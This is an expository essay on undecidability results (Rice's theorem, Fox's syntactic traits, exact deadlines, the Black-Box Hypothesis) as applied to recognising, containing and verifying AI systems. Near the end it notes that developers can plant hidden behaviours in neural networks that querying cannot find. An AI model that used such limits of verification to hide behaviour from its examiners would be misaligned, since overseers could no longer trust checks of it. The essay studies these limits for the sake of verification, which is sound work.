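Fox uses these arguments against Alfonseca and colleagues, who inferred from Rice's theorem that no procedure can recognize superintelligence. The other problems they list, such as whether a machine accepts any string at all or accepts exactly one, concern behaviour, so the theorem covers them. But if superintelligence is syntactic, the theorem does not apply to it, and their conclusion does not follow. This does not show that superintelligence is decidable, which Fox leaves open.

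The objection is weaker against the main result of Alfonseca and colleagues, who prove that harm is undecidable by reducing the halting problem to it directly, without using Rice's theorem. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it means only that a machine's outputs do no harm, but he disputes that definition. Changing the definition would not necessarily rule out a direct reduction, because such reductions can also work for syntactic traits, such as "always halts and has an even number of states".

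Gumbau Mezquita defends the behavioural definition by arguing that "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code". He therefore defines an alignment property as a set of functions, which makes it semantic from the start. But the contrast between behaviour and source code leaves out what happens while a program runs. Writing a secret on a tape and taking a year to reply are both things a system does, but neither affects the function it computes.

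A definition based on outputs can also become syntactic once it includes a deadline. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, begin with a judge that looks only at inputs and outputs, so two machines that compute the same function are either both aligned or both misaligned. They then require an AI system to always halt, which is still a semantic property. They also suggest giving a system that runs past a desired time a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. A machine that meets the deadline can compute the same function as one that misses it, so "aligned and on time" is syntactic.

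This disagreement is partly about which machines count as behaving the same way. Baldan and colleagues' framework makes that choice explicit. We first decide what to record about each program, such as its outputs or running time, and then decide when two records count as equivalent. A trait is extensional relative to those decisions if any two programs with equivalent records either both have it or both lack it.

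"Always halts" can count as semantic or syntactic, depending on how a machine's behavior is defined. Rice's theorem is often stated for the language a machine accepts, meaning the set of inputs to which it answers "yes". Two machines can accept the same language even if one answers "no" to every other input and the other runs forever on those inputs. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* therefore points out that this version of the theorem does not directly cover the question of whether a machine fails to halt on some input, although that question is undecidable.

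Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, groups programs that compute the same function and have similar complexity. Complexity here means how running time grows with the input, so if one program in a group runs in polynomial time, they all do. But this grouping would not capture Fox's deadlines. A version of ChatGPT that took ten times as many steps to give each reply could miss a deadline that the original meets, yet it would be in the same group because its running time grows at the same rate. Recording exact running times would make the deadlines semantic, but Rice's theorem would still not cover them, because it applies only to properties that depend on the function a program computes.

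### Why Fox's theorem cannot settle these traits

Because Rice's theorem does not apply to syntactic traits, Fox suggests using his theorem on finite exceptions instead. He writes that we could prove intelligence undecidable by showing that its semantic part is not empty and that its syntactic part is finite but not empty. He proposes the same approach for morality and for the trait that combines everything we want from an intelligent machine.

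This cannot work if his conjectures are true, because the theorem requires a non-empty semantic part and a time-bounded trait never has one. The conjecture that makes Rice's theorem inapplicable to intelligence therefore makes his own theorem inapplicable too. The extension to decidable syntactic parts doesn't help, because it also requires a non-empty semantic part. Containment also has an empty semantic part, because of the machine that writes and erases a secret.

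Rejecting the conjectures would not make the theorem useful either. Adding a state that a machine never enters should not change whether the machine is intelligent. If that is right, the syntactic part of intelligence is either empty or infinite, but the theorem requires it to be nonempty and finite. The same argument applies to morality.

If no behaviour class fits inside the set of contained machines, none fits inside the smaller set of machines that are contained, moral and intelligent. The semantic part of the combined trait is then empty, so the trait is syntactic if any machine has it. In general, though, a trait that combines several requirements can be semantic even when one of them is syntactic. For example, "always halts, or has an even number of states" is syntactic, but requiring a machine to have that trait and always halt is the same as requiring it to always halt, which is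 semantic. Fox is therefore wrong to claim in a footnote that a combined trait is syntactic whenever at least one of its requirements is.

Fox concludes from his results that, to be able to prove whether any given machine is one we want, we should require more of it than good behaviour. Whether this helps depends on the requirement. Adding "has an even number of states" to "always halts" makes the trait syntactic, but recognizing the machines that have it is just as hard as before. Adding "contains no loops and never calls itself" does help, at least in a simple programming language where every basic instruction finishes. A procedure can check this by reading the code, and every program that passes will halt. The check would accept the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n but reject the summing loop, even though the loop computes the same function and always halts.

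## Which properties of an implementation can be decided

The check for loops and self-calls had to reject some harmless programs. If a decidable check passes only programs that always halt, then for every computable function it rejects some program that computes that function, even if the program always halts. This follows from a theorem that extends Rice's theorem to many syntactic properties.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover syntactic traits, but most of them are undecidable for a simpler reason. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, note that there are uncountably many sets of programs. Every procedure is a finite text, so all procedures can be listed one after another. The sets can't be listed this way because there are too many of them, so most sets have no procedure that decides them. This argument doesn't identify any particular undecidable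 trait, though, and nobody could describe most of the sets it counts.

### A program that does the opposite

Moyen and Simonsen also proved that a trait is undecidable if it contains at least one whole behaviour class and excludes at least one other whole class, regardless of how it divides the remaining programs. In *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) restate this result and give a short proof of a more general version.

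Suppose a regulator must license every program that always returns 0 and refuse every program that always returns 1, but can treat all other programs however it likes. Let D be a procedure that always halts and follows this policy. We write a program S that ignores its input and does the following:

1. Run D on S's own text.
2. If D answers "license", return 1.
3. If D answers "refuse", return 0.

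If D licenses S, then S always returns 1, so D should have refused it. If D refuses S, then S always returns 0, so D should have licensed it. So no such D exists, regardless of how the regulator treats the other programs. To prove the general theorem, we replace "return 1" with a program whose whole class lacks the trait, and "return 0" with one whose whole class has it.

S can obtain its own text because of Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. The usual trick is to store a template of the program with a gap in it, along with an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Programmers use the same trick to write quines, programs that print their own source code.

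The proof relies on D halting for every program. If we knew that a program always returned 0 or always returned 1, we could find out which by running it once. But if D used this method, S would start by running S, which would start by running S, and so on forever. S would never return anything, and D would never halt on S.

Rice's theorem is a special case. A semantic property holds for all implementations in a behaviour class or for none of them, and a nontrivial one holds for at least one class and fails for at least one other.

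If a trait is decidable, there may therefore be behaviours that guarantee it or behaviours that rule it out, but not both. For "does not halt on the empty input within 100 steps", returning 1,000 strokes guarantees the trait. No behaviour rules it out, because every computable function has a program that is slow enough. For "has exactly 50 states", some behaviours rule out the trait. With a fixed tape alphabet, there are only finitely many 50-state machines, so all but finitely many computable functions need a different number of states. No behaviour guarantees the trait, because we can always add an idle state to a machine without changing what it computes.

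### Comparing the two theorems

Fox's theorem on finite exceptions also covers some syntactic traits, and in most of those cases the two-class theorem gives the same answer. A trait's syntactic part includes at least one machine from each behaviour class the trait splits. If the syntactic part is finite, the trait splits only finitely many classes and contains either all or none of each remaining class. Usually it excludes at least one of these remaining classes, and the two-class theorem then applies.

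The exceptions are traits that contain all but finitely many classes and split the rest. For example, let L be a particular machine that never halts, and consider the trait "halts on at least one input, or is L". This trait contains every class except the class of machines that never halt, which it splits because L has the trait and the other machines in that class don't. The trait is undecidable by Fox's theorem, but the two-class theorem does not apply to it.

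Unlike Fox's theorem, the two-class theorem can handle infinitely many exceptions. For example, consider the trait "always halts, or halts on at least one input and has an even number of states". Every machine that always halts has this trait, and no machine that never halts has it, so the trait is undecidable by the two-class theorem. Fox's theorem does not apply, because infinitely many machines halt on only some inputs and have an even number of states.

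| Trait | Contains a whole class? | Excludes a whole class? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halts, or halts on at least one input and has an even number of states | Yes | Yes | No, by the two-class theorem |
| Halts on at least one input, or is L | Yes | No | No, by Fox's theorem |
| Always halts, or has an even number of states | Yes | No | No, but neither theorem applies |
| Always halts and has an even number of states | No | Yes | No, but neither theorem applies |
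| Does not halt on the empty input within 100 steps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has 50 states (fixed alphabet) | No | Yes | Yes |

The two-class theorem is more useful for traits that people care about, because it still applies when idle states don't affect the trait. But it applies only if some input-output behaviour guarantees the trait, and no such behaviour guarantees that a program is fast.

### Right answers, fast enough

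"Intelligent" could mean giving the right answers fast enough. To study traits like this, Asperti defined a complexity clique as a set of programs that, if it contains a program, also contains every other program that computes the same function in the same time up to a constant factor. This means that on all large enough inputs, neither program takes more than some fixed multiple of the other's time.

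Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, both put a list in order. For a list of n items, merge sort takes time proportional to n log n, while insertion sort can take time proportional to n². The ratio of n² to n log n is about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million, and it grows without limit, so the two times differ by more than a constant factor. "Sorts correctly in time proportional to n log n" is therefore a syntactic trait, but it is also a complexity clique.

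Asperti proved that every nontrivial complexity clique is undecidable. The proof uses the same program P as the proof of Rice's theorem. P runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs b on P's own input. If M halts on x, running it takes the same number of steps whatever P's input is. P then computes the same function as b, in the same time up to a constant factor, so P is in the clique if and only if b is. If M runs forever on x, P never halts on any input, so it is in the clique if and only if the endless loop is. A decider for the clique would therefore solve the halting problem. The proof assumes that the time needed to run one program after another is about the sum of their running times.

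Baldan and colleagues apply this to sorting. No procedure can decide whether a program sorts correctly in time proportional to n log n. Nor can a procedure decide whether a program's running time grows at most as fast as n log n, or at least as fast, even if we ignore what the program computes. Similar results hold for other rates of growth.

"Runs in polynomial time" is also a nontrivial complexity clique, so it is undecidable. It is not even semi-decidable, because Asperti proved that every semi-decidable clique is a semantic trait, and this one is syntactic. We can also show this directly with a program that does the following on an input of length n:

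1. Simulate M on x for n steps.
2. If M has halted by then, waste 2ⁿ steps.
3. Return 0.

If M never halts on x, the program skips the second step and runs in polynomial time. If M halts on x, the program takes exponential time on all long enough inputs. Suppose a procedure could eventually confirm, for every polynomial-time program, that it runs in polynomial time. It would then eventually confirm that M never halts on x whenever that is true, so running it alongside M would solve the halting problem.

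This program returns 0 on every input, whether or not M halts. So running time would remain undecidable even if we knew which function each program computed.

We also cannot semi-decide whether a program fails to run in polynomial time. A program that ignores its input, runs M on x and then stops runs in polynomial time if M halts on x and runs forever otherwise. A procedure that eventually detected every program that does not run in polynomial time would therefore detect every M that never halts on x, which is again impossible. By contrast, a search for a forbidden output can at least find every program that produces it.

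"Runs in polynomial time" is different from "computes a function that some program can compute in polynomial time". A program that sorts a list by trying every possible order has the second property but not the first. The second property is semantic, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

If "fast enough" means polynomial time, then "gives the right answers, fast enough" is a complexity clique, and it is undecidable as long as at least one program has it. Baldan and colleagues' version of the two-class theorem also covers properties that are not cliques. Never answering is one combination of answers and growth rate, and it surely rules out intelligence. Intelligence would therefore be undecidable if some other combination guaranteed it.

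However, a growth rate leaves out constant factors, so it cannot guarantee that a program is fast enough to count as intelligent. The deadlines Fox had in mind require results about exact numbers of steps.

### Exact deadlines

Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asked when a procedure can decide whether a machine takes at most T(n) steps on every input of length n, for every n, where T is a given function. His machines either halt with "yes" or "no" or run forever.

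We can decide whether a machine always meets a constant deadline. If a machine always stops within 1,000 steps, it never gets past the first 1,000 symbols of its input, so longer inputs cannot make it take longer. We only need to test inputs of up to 1,000 symbols, although with a two-symbol alphabet there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ of these. The same argument works for a deadline of T(n) steps on inputs of length n, whenever T(n) is less than n + 1 for at least one n, because a machine that meets the deadline at that length stops before it can detect the end of the input.

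For machines with several tapes, every other deadline is undecidable. Suppose we want to know whether a machine H halts when started on a blank tape. We build a machine that moves one square along its input at each step while simulating H on another tape. If it reaches the end of an input of length n before H halts, it stops after n + 1 steps. If H halts first, it loops forever. The new machine therefore meets the deadline n + 1, or any longer one, exactly when H never halts.

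A machine with one tape has to keep time and simulate H on the same tape, which takes longer. In Gajser's construction, the machine fills most of the input area with zeros and sweeps back and forth across it, simulating at least one step of H every two sweeps. Each sweep erases a fixed fraction of the remaining zeros, so they run out after about log n sweeps. Since each sweep takes about n steps, the machine needs time proportional to n log n. Gajser concluded that it is undecidable whether a one-tape machine meets a deadline that grows at least as fast as n log n and is never less than n + 1.

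He found that deadlines below that rate are decidable, provided that T is a reasonably well-behaved function, such as 3n + 2 or (n + 1)√log(n + 2). The proof uses crossing sequences. A crossing sequence lists the machine's state each time the head crosses the boundary between two particular squares, and it contains all the information the machine carries across that boundary. If two boundaries within the input have the same crossing sequence, we can cut out everything between them without changing the machine's answer.

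The total number of steps is the sum of the lengths of the crossing sequences. If a machine takes far fewer than n log n steps, most boundaries must have sequences much shorter than log n. There are fewer than n different sequences that short, so on a long input some boundaries must have the same sequence. Gajser used this to put a computable limit on the length of every crossing sequence of a machine that runs within the time bound. A procedure can then check the machine by examining finitely many pieces of input and the ways they can fit together.

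| Deadline for inputs of length n | One tape | Several tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | Decidable | Decidable |
| 3n + 2 steps | Decidable | Undecidable |
| n² + 1 steps | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Some constant number of steps, which may differ between machines | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Some polynomial number of steps, which may differ between machines | Undecidable | Undecidable |

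The table omits the deadline n² because it is trivially decidable. No machine meets it, since it allows zero steps on the empty input and every machine takes at least one.

Even when a procedure can decide whether a machine meets a deadline, the check can be very slow. *Verifying Time Complexity of Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2015) proves that checking whether a one-tape machine meets a deadline of Cn + D is co-NP-complete when C is at least 2 and D is at least 1. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time only if P = NP. The time needed also depends on C. For the deadline 41n + 1, it cannot grow more slowly than the tenth power of the number of states.

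These results also make it decidable whether a one-tape machine gives right answers by an exact deadline of Cn + D. A procedure can convert any one-tape machine that meets this deadline into a finite automaton, a device that reads its input once and has a fixed amount of memory. We can check whether any two finite automata always give the same answers. So if a finite automaton can give the right answers, we can compare the converted machine with it. If none can, no one-tape machine can give them by the deadline, so the answer is always no.

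But machines this limited could hardly be intelligent. A finite automaton cannot check whether a word of arbitrary length reads the same backwards, because it would have to remember the first half. Above the n log n threshold, the problem becomes undecidable even if the right answer is always "yes", because Gajser's machine can answer "yes" whenever it halts. Ordinary programs are more like machines with several tapes, since they can keep a counter in one variable while working on others.

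### A secret written on the tape

Fox's condition for containment includes not revealing a secret while computing the output. One precise version is "never writes the launch code on its tape, whatever the input". This trait contains no whole behaviour class, because we can make any machine write the code and then erase it without changing what it computes, so neither the two-class theorem nor Fox's theorem applies. We can still prove the trait undecidable by reducing the halting problem to it.

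Given a machine M and an input x, we build a machine K that takes a number n and does the following:

1. Simulate M on x for n steps, using a separate set of symbols that do not occur in the launch code.
2. If M has halted by then, write the launch code and erase it.
3. Clear the tape and return 0.

The separate symbols keep K from writing the code by accident during the simulation. If M halts on x after, say, 5,000 steps, K writes the code for every n that is 5,000 or greater. If M never halts on x, K never writes it. A procedure that decides whether a machine ever writes the code would therefore solve the halting problem.

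K always halts and returns 0, so its outputs don't show whether it ever writes the code. An examiner who watches the tape while trying more and more inputs will eventually see the code if K ever writes it, but may never be able to confirm that K doesn't write it.

This proves part of what Fox suspected about containment. He also wanted to include leaks through other channels, such as the movements of the head. The same proof would work for those if we had a definition of a leak precise enough to show that simulating M leaks nothing. An arbitrary M might happen to spell out the code with its head movements, and K would then leak the code even if M never halted.

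Some similar-looking traits are decidable, such as whether a machine that moves its head at every step ever moves it left when started on a blank tape. As long as the head has only moved right, it is scanning a blank square, so the machine's state alone determines what it does next. If a machine with q states has not moved left or halted after q steps, it must have repeated a state, and it will keep moving right forever. Running the machine for q steps is therefore enough to decide the question. The trait is syntactic, because we could add a left move to any machine without changing its output.

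If the secret is a single symbol, we can also check whether any rule in the machine's table writes that symbol. If none does, the machine can never write it. This check rejects machines that have such a rule but never use it, so passing it is sufficient for secrecy but not necessary.

### Invariants and false alarms

Programmers often want to know what is true at a given point in a program. In the summing loop, for example, the running total equals i(i+1)/2 just after the loop has added the number i. An invariant is a statement that holds every time a program reaches a given point. Invariants help programmers check for errors. If x is never zero at a line that divides by x, that line cannot cause a division by zero. Invariants are generally syntactic, because another program for the same function may not have that variable or line.

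Baldan and colleagues prove that invariants are undecidable even in a very simple language. Its programs can set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another, add 1, and continue along a path only if two values are equal. They can also branch arbitrarily, so the analysis has to consider every path. The language has no built-in test for whether two variables x and y differ, but a program can construct one by starting a new variable z at either x + 1 or y + 1 and repeatedly adding 1. If z starts at x + 1 and reaches y, y is larger, and if it starts at y + 1 and reaches x, x is larger. If x and y are equal, z never reaches either.

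With this test, the language can express any computation. Baldan and colleagues then show that no procedure can decide whether a nontrivial statement about the variables holds at a given point in the program for every input, or whether it holds for at least one. The result covers detecting division by zero, finding variables that always have the same value, and finding code that never runs.

Some of these questions become decidable without the equality tests. Michael Karr's algorithm finds every linear equation, such as 2x − 3y = 1, that holds at a given point in a program whose assignments are also linear. Practical tools extend his method to programs with tests by ignoring the tests they cannot handle. These tools find only true equations, but they may miss some.

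The general framework behind these results is called abstract semantics, and in it we choose what to record about each program. The self-referential proof still works if the choice meets two conditions. First, fixing some of a program's inputs in advance, including inputs computed by another program, must give a new program with an equivalent record for the remaining inputs. Second, some interpreter must be able to run every program without changing its record, up to equivalence. Growth rates of running time meet both conditions on one-tape machines. Exact running times cannot meet both, because "halts on the empty input within 100 steps" would then be undecidable, and we can decide it by running the program for 100 steps.

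The two-class theorem also limits checkers that are allowed to raise false alarms. Suppose a checker always halts and flags every program that can output the forbidden string, but may also flag some harmless ones. The set of flagged programs is decidable and contains whole behaviour classes, such as all the programs that output the forbidden string on every input. By the theorem, it cannot exclude any whole class. So for every harmless function, including the one that always returns 0, the checker flags at least one program that computes it.

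For each harmless function, the checker must flag infinitely many programs that compute it. Suppose, for example, that it flagged only finitely many programs that always return 0. We could make those programs exceptions, and the new checker would still flag every dangerous program but none that always return 0, which the theorem rules out.

The same limit applies to properties of running time. Baldan and colleagues consider a verifier that certifies only programs whose running time grows at least as fast as n³. It must fail to certify some programs that take exponential time, even though exponential time grows much faster than n³. A lack of certification therefore doesn't establish anything about how fast a program's running time grows.

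These theorems do not establish how often a checker will raise a false alarm on the programs people write. Developers can also change a program that fails a check so that it passes. For example, a checker could pass only programs that end with an output filter. It would reject every harmless program without one, but developers could make any of these programs pass by adding the filter, which would not change the function the program computes.

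## What reading the code adds when the property is behavioural

A complete table of inputs and outputs would be enough to answer any semantic question without the code, but such a table is usually infinite or far too long to read. The code is short and determines the whole table. How much an examiner gains by reading it depends on the kind of code and on how much computation the examiner can do.

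### A bound on the shortest program

Hoyrup and Rojas (2015), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, compare two procedures with no time limit. One receives a function's outputs as an endless list, f(0), f(1), f(2), ..., and can read as much of it as needed. The other receives a program for the function, and can always imitate the first by running the program. They prove that, for deciding or semi-deciding a property of the function, the only other useful information the program provides is an upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

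The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. An endless list of zeros has very low complexity. A list that starts with the results of a million coin flips and continues with zeros almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than store the results. Having a complexity of at most 100 bits is a semantic property, because it depends only on the function and not on which program computes it. No finite number of outputs can establish this property, since the list might continue in a complicated way. But anyone who has a program for the function can count its bits, and the function's complexity can't be higher than that count.

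The bound often doesn't help. For programs that always halt, mathematicians proved around 1960 that any semantic property decidable from the program is also decidable from its outputs. The bound can help with semi-decision, where the procedure only has to confirm the programs that have the property. Richard Friedberg found the first example in 1958.

His example concerns programs that print an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Call a number n simple if some program shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits prints n zeros and then a 1. Most numbers aren't simple, because there are too few short programs, but 2^1,000,000 is, because a short program can count that far. A sequence has Friedberg's property if it contains only zeros, or if the number of zeros before the first 1 is simple. Given a 100-bit program, we can look for the property as follows:

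1. Run the program until it has printed 2^102 symbols.
2. If they are all zeros, confirm the property. Either the program never prints a 1, or it first prints n zeros, where n is at least 2^102. In that case log₂ n − 1 is at least 101, so the 100-bit program itself shows that n is simple.
3. If a 1 appears after n zeros, run every program shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits in parallel, and confirm the property if one of them prints n zeros and then a 1.

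An examiner who sees only the sequence cannot do this. To confirm the sequence of all zeros, the examiner would have to stop reading at some point. The examiner would then also confirm a sequence whose first 1 comes after that point, following a number of zeros that isn't simple.

Reading the code adds more when the language is restricted. In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) considers functions computable with only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, as in the summing loop. These programs always halt, and we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Take the property "for every n, one of the first n programs gives the same first n outputs as this one". For program 5,000, we only need to check values of n up to 4,999, because after that program 5,000 is itself one of the first n. We can therefore decide the property from the code. We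 could never confirm it from the outputs alone, because the next output might be a number that none of the early programs gives at that position.

Here too, the code adds only a bound. Suppose we can see a function's outputs and know that one of the first 5,000 programs computes it. We run the code-reading procedure on all 5,000 and, meanwhile, rule out each candidate whose outputs differ from the function's. Once every candidate has been ruled out or has passed, we can confirm the property, because the program that computes the function is never ruled out and so must have passed.

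### Sixty input bits

These theorems ignore how much computation a procedure needs, and one that reads 2^102 symbols could never finish in practice. For a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT, the amount of computation is the only obstacle, because trying every input would settle any question about its behaviour. The same is true of a feed-forward network running on a digital computer, which is equivalent to such a circuit.

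Suppose a circuit with 60 input bits outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. An examiner with black-box access may need 2^60 queries to find that input, which would take about 36 years at a billion queries per second. A year of random testing at that rate has less than a 3% chance of finding it. Even if 100 inputs produced a 1, a year of random testing would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

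Random queries work much better for common behaviour. If the circuit outputs 1 on 1% of its inputs, 500 random queries will find an example more than 99% of the time.

The 60-bit circuit can be very small. It can check that the first bit is 1, the second is 0, the third is 1 and so on, using 59 AND gates and a NOT gate for each bit that has to be 0. Anyone who reads the formula "x₁ and not x₂ and x₃ …" can immediately write down the input and confirm it with one query.

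Reading other circuits reveals less. For example, a circuit could treat its 60 input bits as two 30-bit numbers and output 1 only if the first is smaller than the second and their product is a stored number N. If N is the product of two different 30-bit primes, only one input gives a 1. That input isn't written in the circuit, but we can see from the code that factoring N would give it, which takes at most about a billion divisions. If the primes had 1,024 bits each, we could still see what the circuit does, but no published method would find the factors in a feasible time.

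### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Some behavioural questions about circuits are easy to answer without reading the code. For example, one query is enough to check whether a circuit outputs 1 when all its input bits are 0. Rice's theorem therefore has no direct counterpart in which every nontrivial semantic property of circuits is hard to check. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proposed a different counterpart, now called the Black-Box Hypothesis. It states that if a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide a semantic property by reading the circuit, then another such algorithm can decide it by querying the circuit, given the number of input bits and an upper bound on the circuit's size.

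Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem shows what can be learned from outputs and a bound on size when time is unlimited, and the Black-Box Hypothesis is a conjecture about the same question when time is short.

A proof of the hypothesis would also settle the best-known open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The problem of whether a circuit ever outputs 1, called Circuit-SAT, is in NP because we can check a proposed input by running the circuit. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, so if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it, then P = NP. The hypothesis implies that P and NP differ, for the following reasons:

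1. Suppose P = NP. Then a polynomial-time algorithm can read any circuit and determine whether it ever outputs 1.
2. An algorithm that can only query the circuit needs about 2^n queries for n input bits. Knowing the circuit's size doesn't help, because a circuit that outputs 1 on a single input needs fewer than 2n gates.
3. "Ever outputs 1" is therefore a counterexample to the Black-Box Hypothesis.

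The argument doesn't work in reverse. Even if P and NP differ, some other property might be easy to read from a circuit but infeasible to find by querying.

### What a counterexample would lead to

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues conjecture in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017) that the hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT has a reasonably efficient algorithm. They prove that certain kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis would yield such an algorithm.

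The simplest case is the property "outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs". An examiner limited to queries would have to try every input, because changing the output on any one of them changes the answer. Suppose that an efficient algorithm could nevertheless decide this property by reading the circuit. We could then test whether a circuit C ever outputs 1:

1. Use a method of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani to turn C into a list of n circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If C does, then with probability at least 1/2 some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
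2. Run the algorithm on every circuit on the list.
3. If it finds one that outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs, conclude that C outputs 1 somewhere.

The test can only go wrong by missing a C that outputs 1, and repeating it 20 times reduces the chance of this to less than one in a million.

For other properties, Impagliazzo and colleagues start from a sensitive circuit F, meaning that for many inputs, changing F's output on that input alone would change whether F has the property. They combine F with each circuit on the list so that the result differs from F only where the listed circuit outputs 1. They also shift that difference to a random place, so that it may land on a sensitive input. If only one of F and the combined circuit has the property, C must output 1 somewhere.

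The main theorem applies if the property is easy to decide from the code and, for almost every n, some fairly small F is sensitive on exponentially many inputs. Circuit-SAT would then have solving circuits of subexponential size, meaning their size grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c, as 2^√n does. Each n needs its own solving circuit, with F built in, because there may be no quick way to find F. If the property depends only on how many inputs produce a 1, the solving circuits have polynomial size. The conjecture is still unproved because a counterexample might not have a suitable F.

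### A program that can test itself

Reading the code does beat querying in one weaker version of the problem, where the examiner only has to be right about a chosen family of circuits. Barak and his co-authors proved this, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

The idea is easier to follow with programs than with circuits. Let S be a program that stores two random 200-bit secrets, a and b, and accepts two kinds of request:

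- Given a string, S returns b if the string is a, and 0 otherwise.
- Given the text of a program, S runs that program on a for a limited time and returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Let S₀ be a program that handles the second kind of request the same way as S but always returns 0 to the first. An examiner who can only make queries would have to guess a 200-bit secret to tell S from S₀. An examiner who has the code can submit that code to the program as a request of the second kind, and S will return 1 while S₀ will return 0. This works with any sufficiently fast program for the same function, so the examiner is using the code to learn about behaviour.

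A circuit can't take its own description as input, because the description is longer than the input. Barak and his co-authors used encryption to get around this, which is why they needed one-way functions. The result leaves the Black-Box Hypothesis itself open, because a counterexample must be a property that an algorithm can decide for every circuit.

### Other examiners and other code

Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, vary both the examiner and the code, and prove the hypothesis for some weak examiners. One such examiner is a polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can each take any number of inputs. Such circuits cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s).

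The proof follows that of Rice's theorem, with parity in place of the halting problem. Suppose that this examiner could read any circuit and decide a semantic property that some circuit C has and the circuit that always outputs 0 lacks. For any string y, we can write a circuit that computes the parity of y, then gives the same output as C if the parity is odd and 0 if it is even. Writing this circuit only requires copying y into a template, so the examiner could compute the parity of y by checking whether the circuit has the property, but it is impossible for this examiner to compute parity. The examiner is too weak to run the circuit it reads, so it would learn more from a single query than from the whole code.

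Chapman and Williams also consider nondeterministic circuits, which have extra inputs and output 1 if any setting of those extra inputs would produce a 1. They prove that for these circuits, under mild conditions, the Black-Box Hypothesis holds for a class of examiners exactly when no examiner in the class can solve the satisfiability problem.

With simpler code, reading it can save a lot of work or only a little. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of a read-once branching program, a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time and never tests the same bit twice on any path. We can find out whether it ever outputs 1 by checking whether any path leads from the start to a 1, which is quick even for a large flowchart. An examiner limited to queries may have to try nearly all 2^n inputs. Having the code saves little for formulas that use only AND and OR and mention each input once, because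 an examiner can reconstruct such a formula exactly with a number of queries proportional to n².

### What changed in 2026

Impagliazzo and colleagues presented their main theorem as evidence that the Black-Box Hypothesis would be hard to disprove, because a counterexample of the kind the theorem covers would refute a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the conjecture. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves the problem in subexponential time and also counts the solutions. The link to the Exponential Time Hypothesis is therefore no longer a reason to expect that counterexamples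 are hard to find.

The theorem's full conclusion, a subexponential solution to Circuit-SAT, would still be new. To turn a circuit into a 3-SAT problem, we need a variable for each gate as well as each input. The new algorithm is therefore guaranteed to take subexponential time in the number of inputs only if the number of gates is at most proportional to the number of inputs. But for circuits with, say, at most ten gates per input bit, an algorithm that reads the circuit can determine in subexponential time whether the circuit ever outputs 1, while one that only queries it needs about 2^n queries, where n is the number of input bits. This doesn't refute the Black-Box Hypothesis, because subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time.

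The new algorithms may also have no practical use. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so it would not help with 60 input bits.

A proof of the Black-Box Hypothesis would settle P versus NP, so nobody had publicly proved the hypothesis by 28 November 2026, when P versus NP was still publicly unsettled. That day, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported that most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, and quoted Aaronson as feeling that a proof of this "is not far". Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers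 have regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. A proof of P ≠ NP would still leave the Black-Box Hypothesis open.

These open questions are about algorithms that must handle every circuit, but an examiner usually has one particular system to check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can build a neural network with hidden behaviours that no feasible amount of querying will find. Whether a network has such a behaviour is a semantic question, because the right input would reveal it, but in practice an examiner who doesn't know that input has to look for evidence in the weights.

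## Verifying neural networks from their weights

Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network with fixed precision, a limited input length and a limited number of steps, because trying every input would settle any question about its behaviour, as it would for a Boolean circuit. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so a practical verifier has to use the weights to reason about many inputs at once. How hard this is depends on the architecture and on what we assume about precision and input length.

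### Feed-forward networks

Each neuron in a typical feed-forward network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The usual verification problem is to determine whether any input in an allowed set produces an output in a forbidden set, where both sets are described by linear inequalities. For example, the allowed inputs might be all images that differ from a certain photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 in each pixel, and the forbidden outputs might be those that classify the image as anything other than a stop sign.

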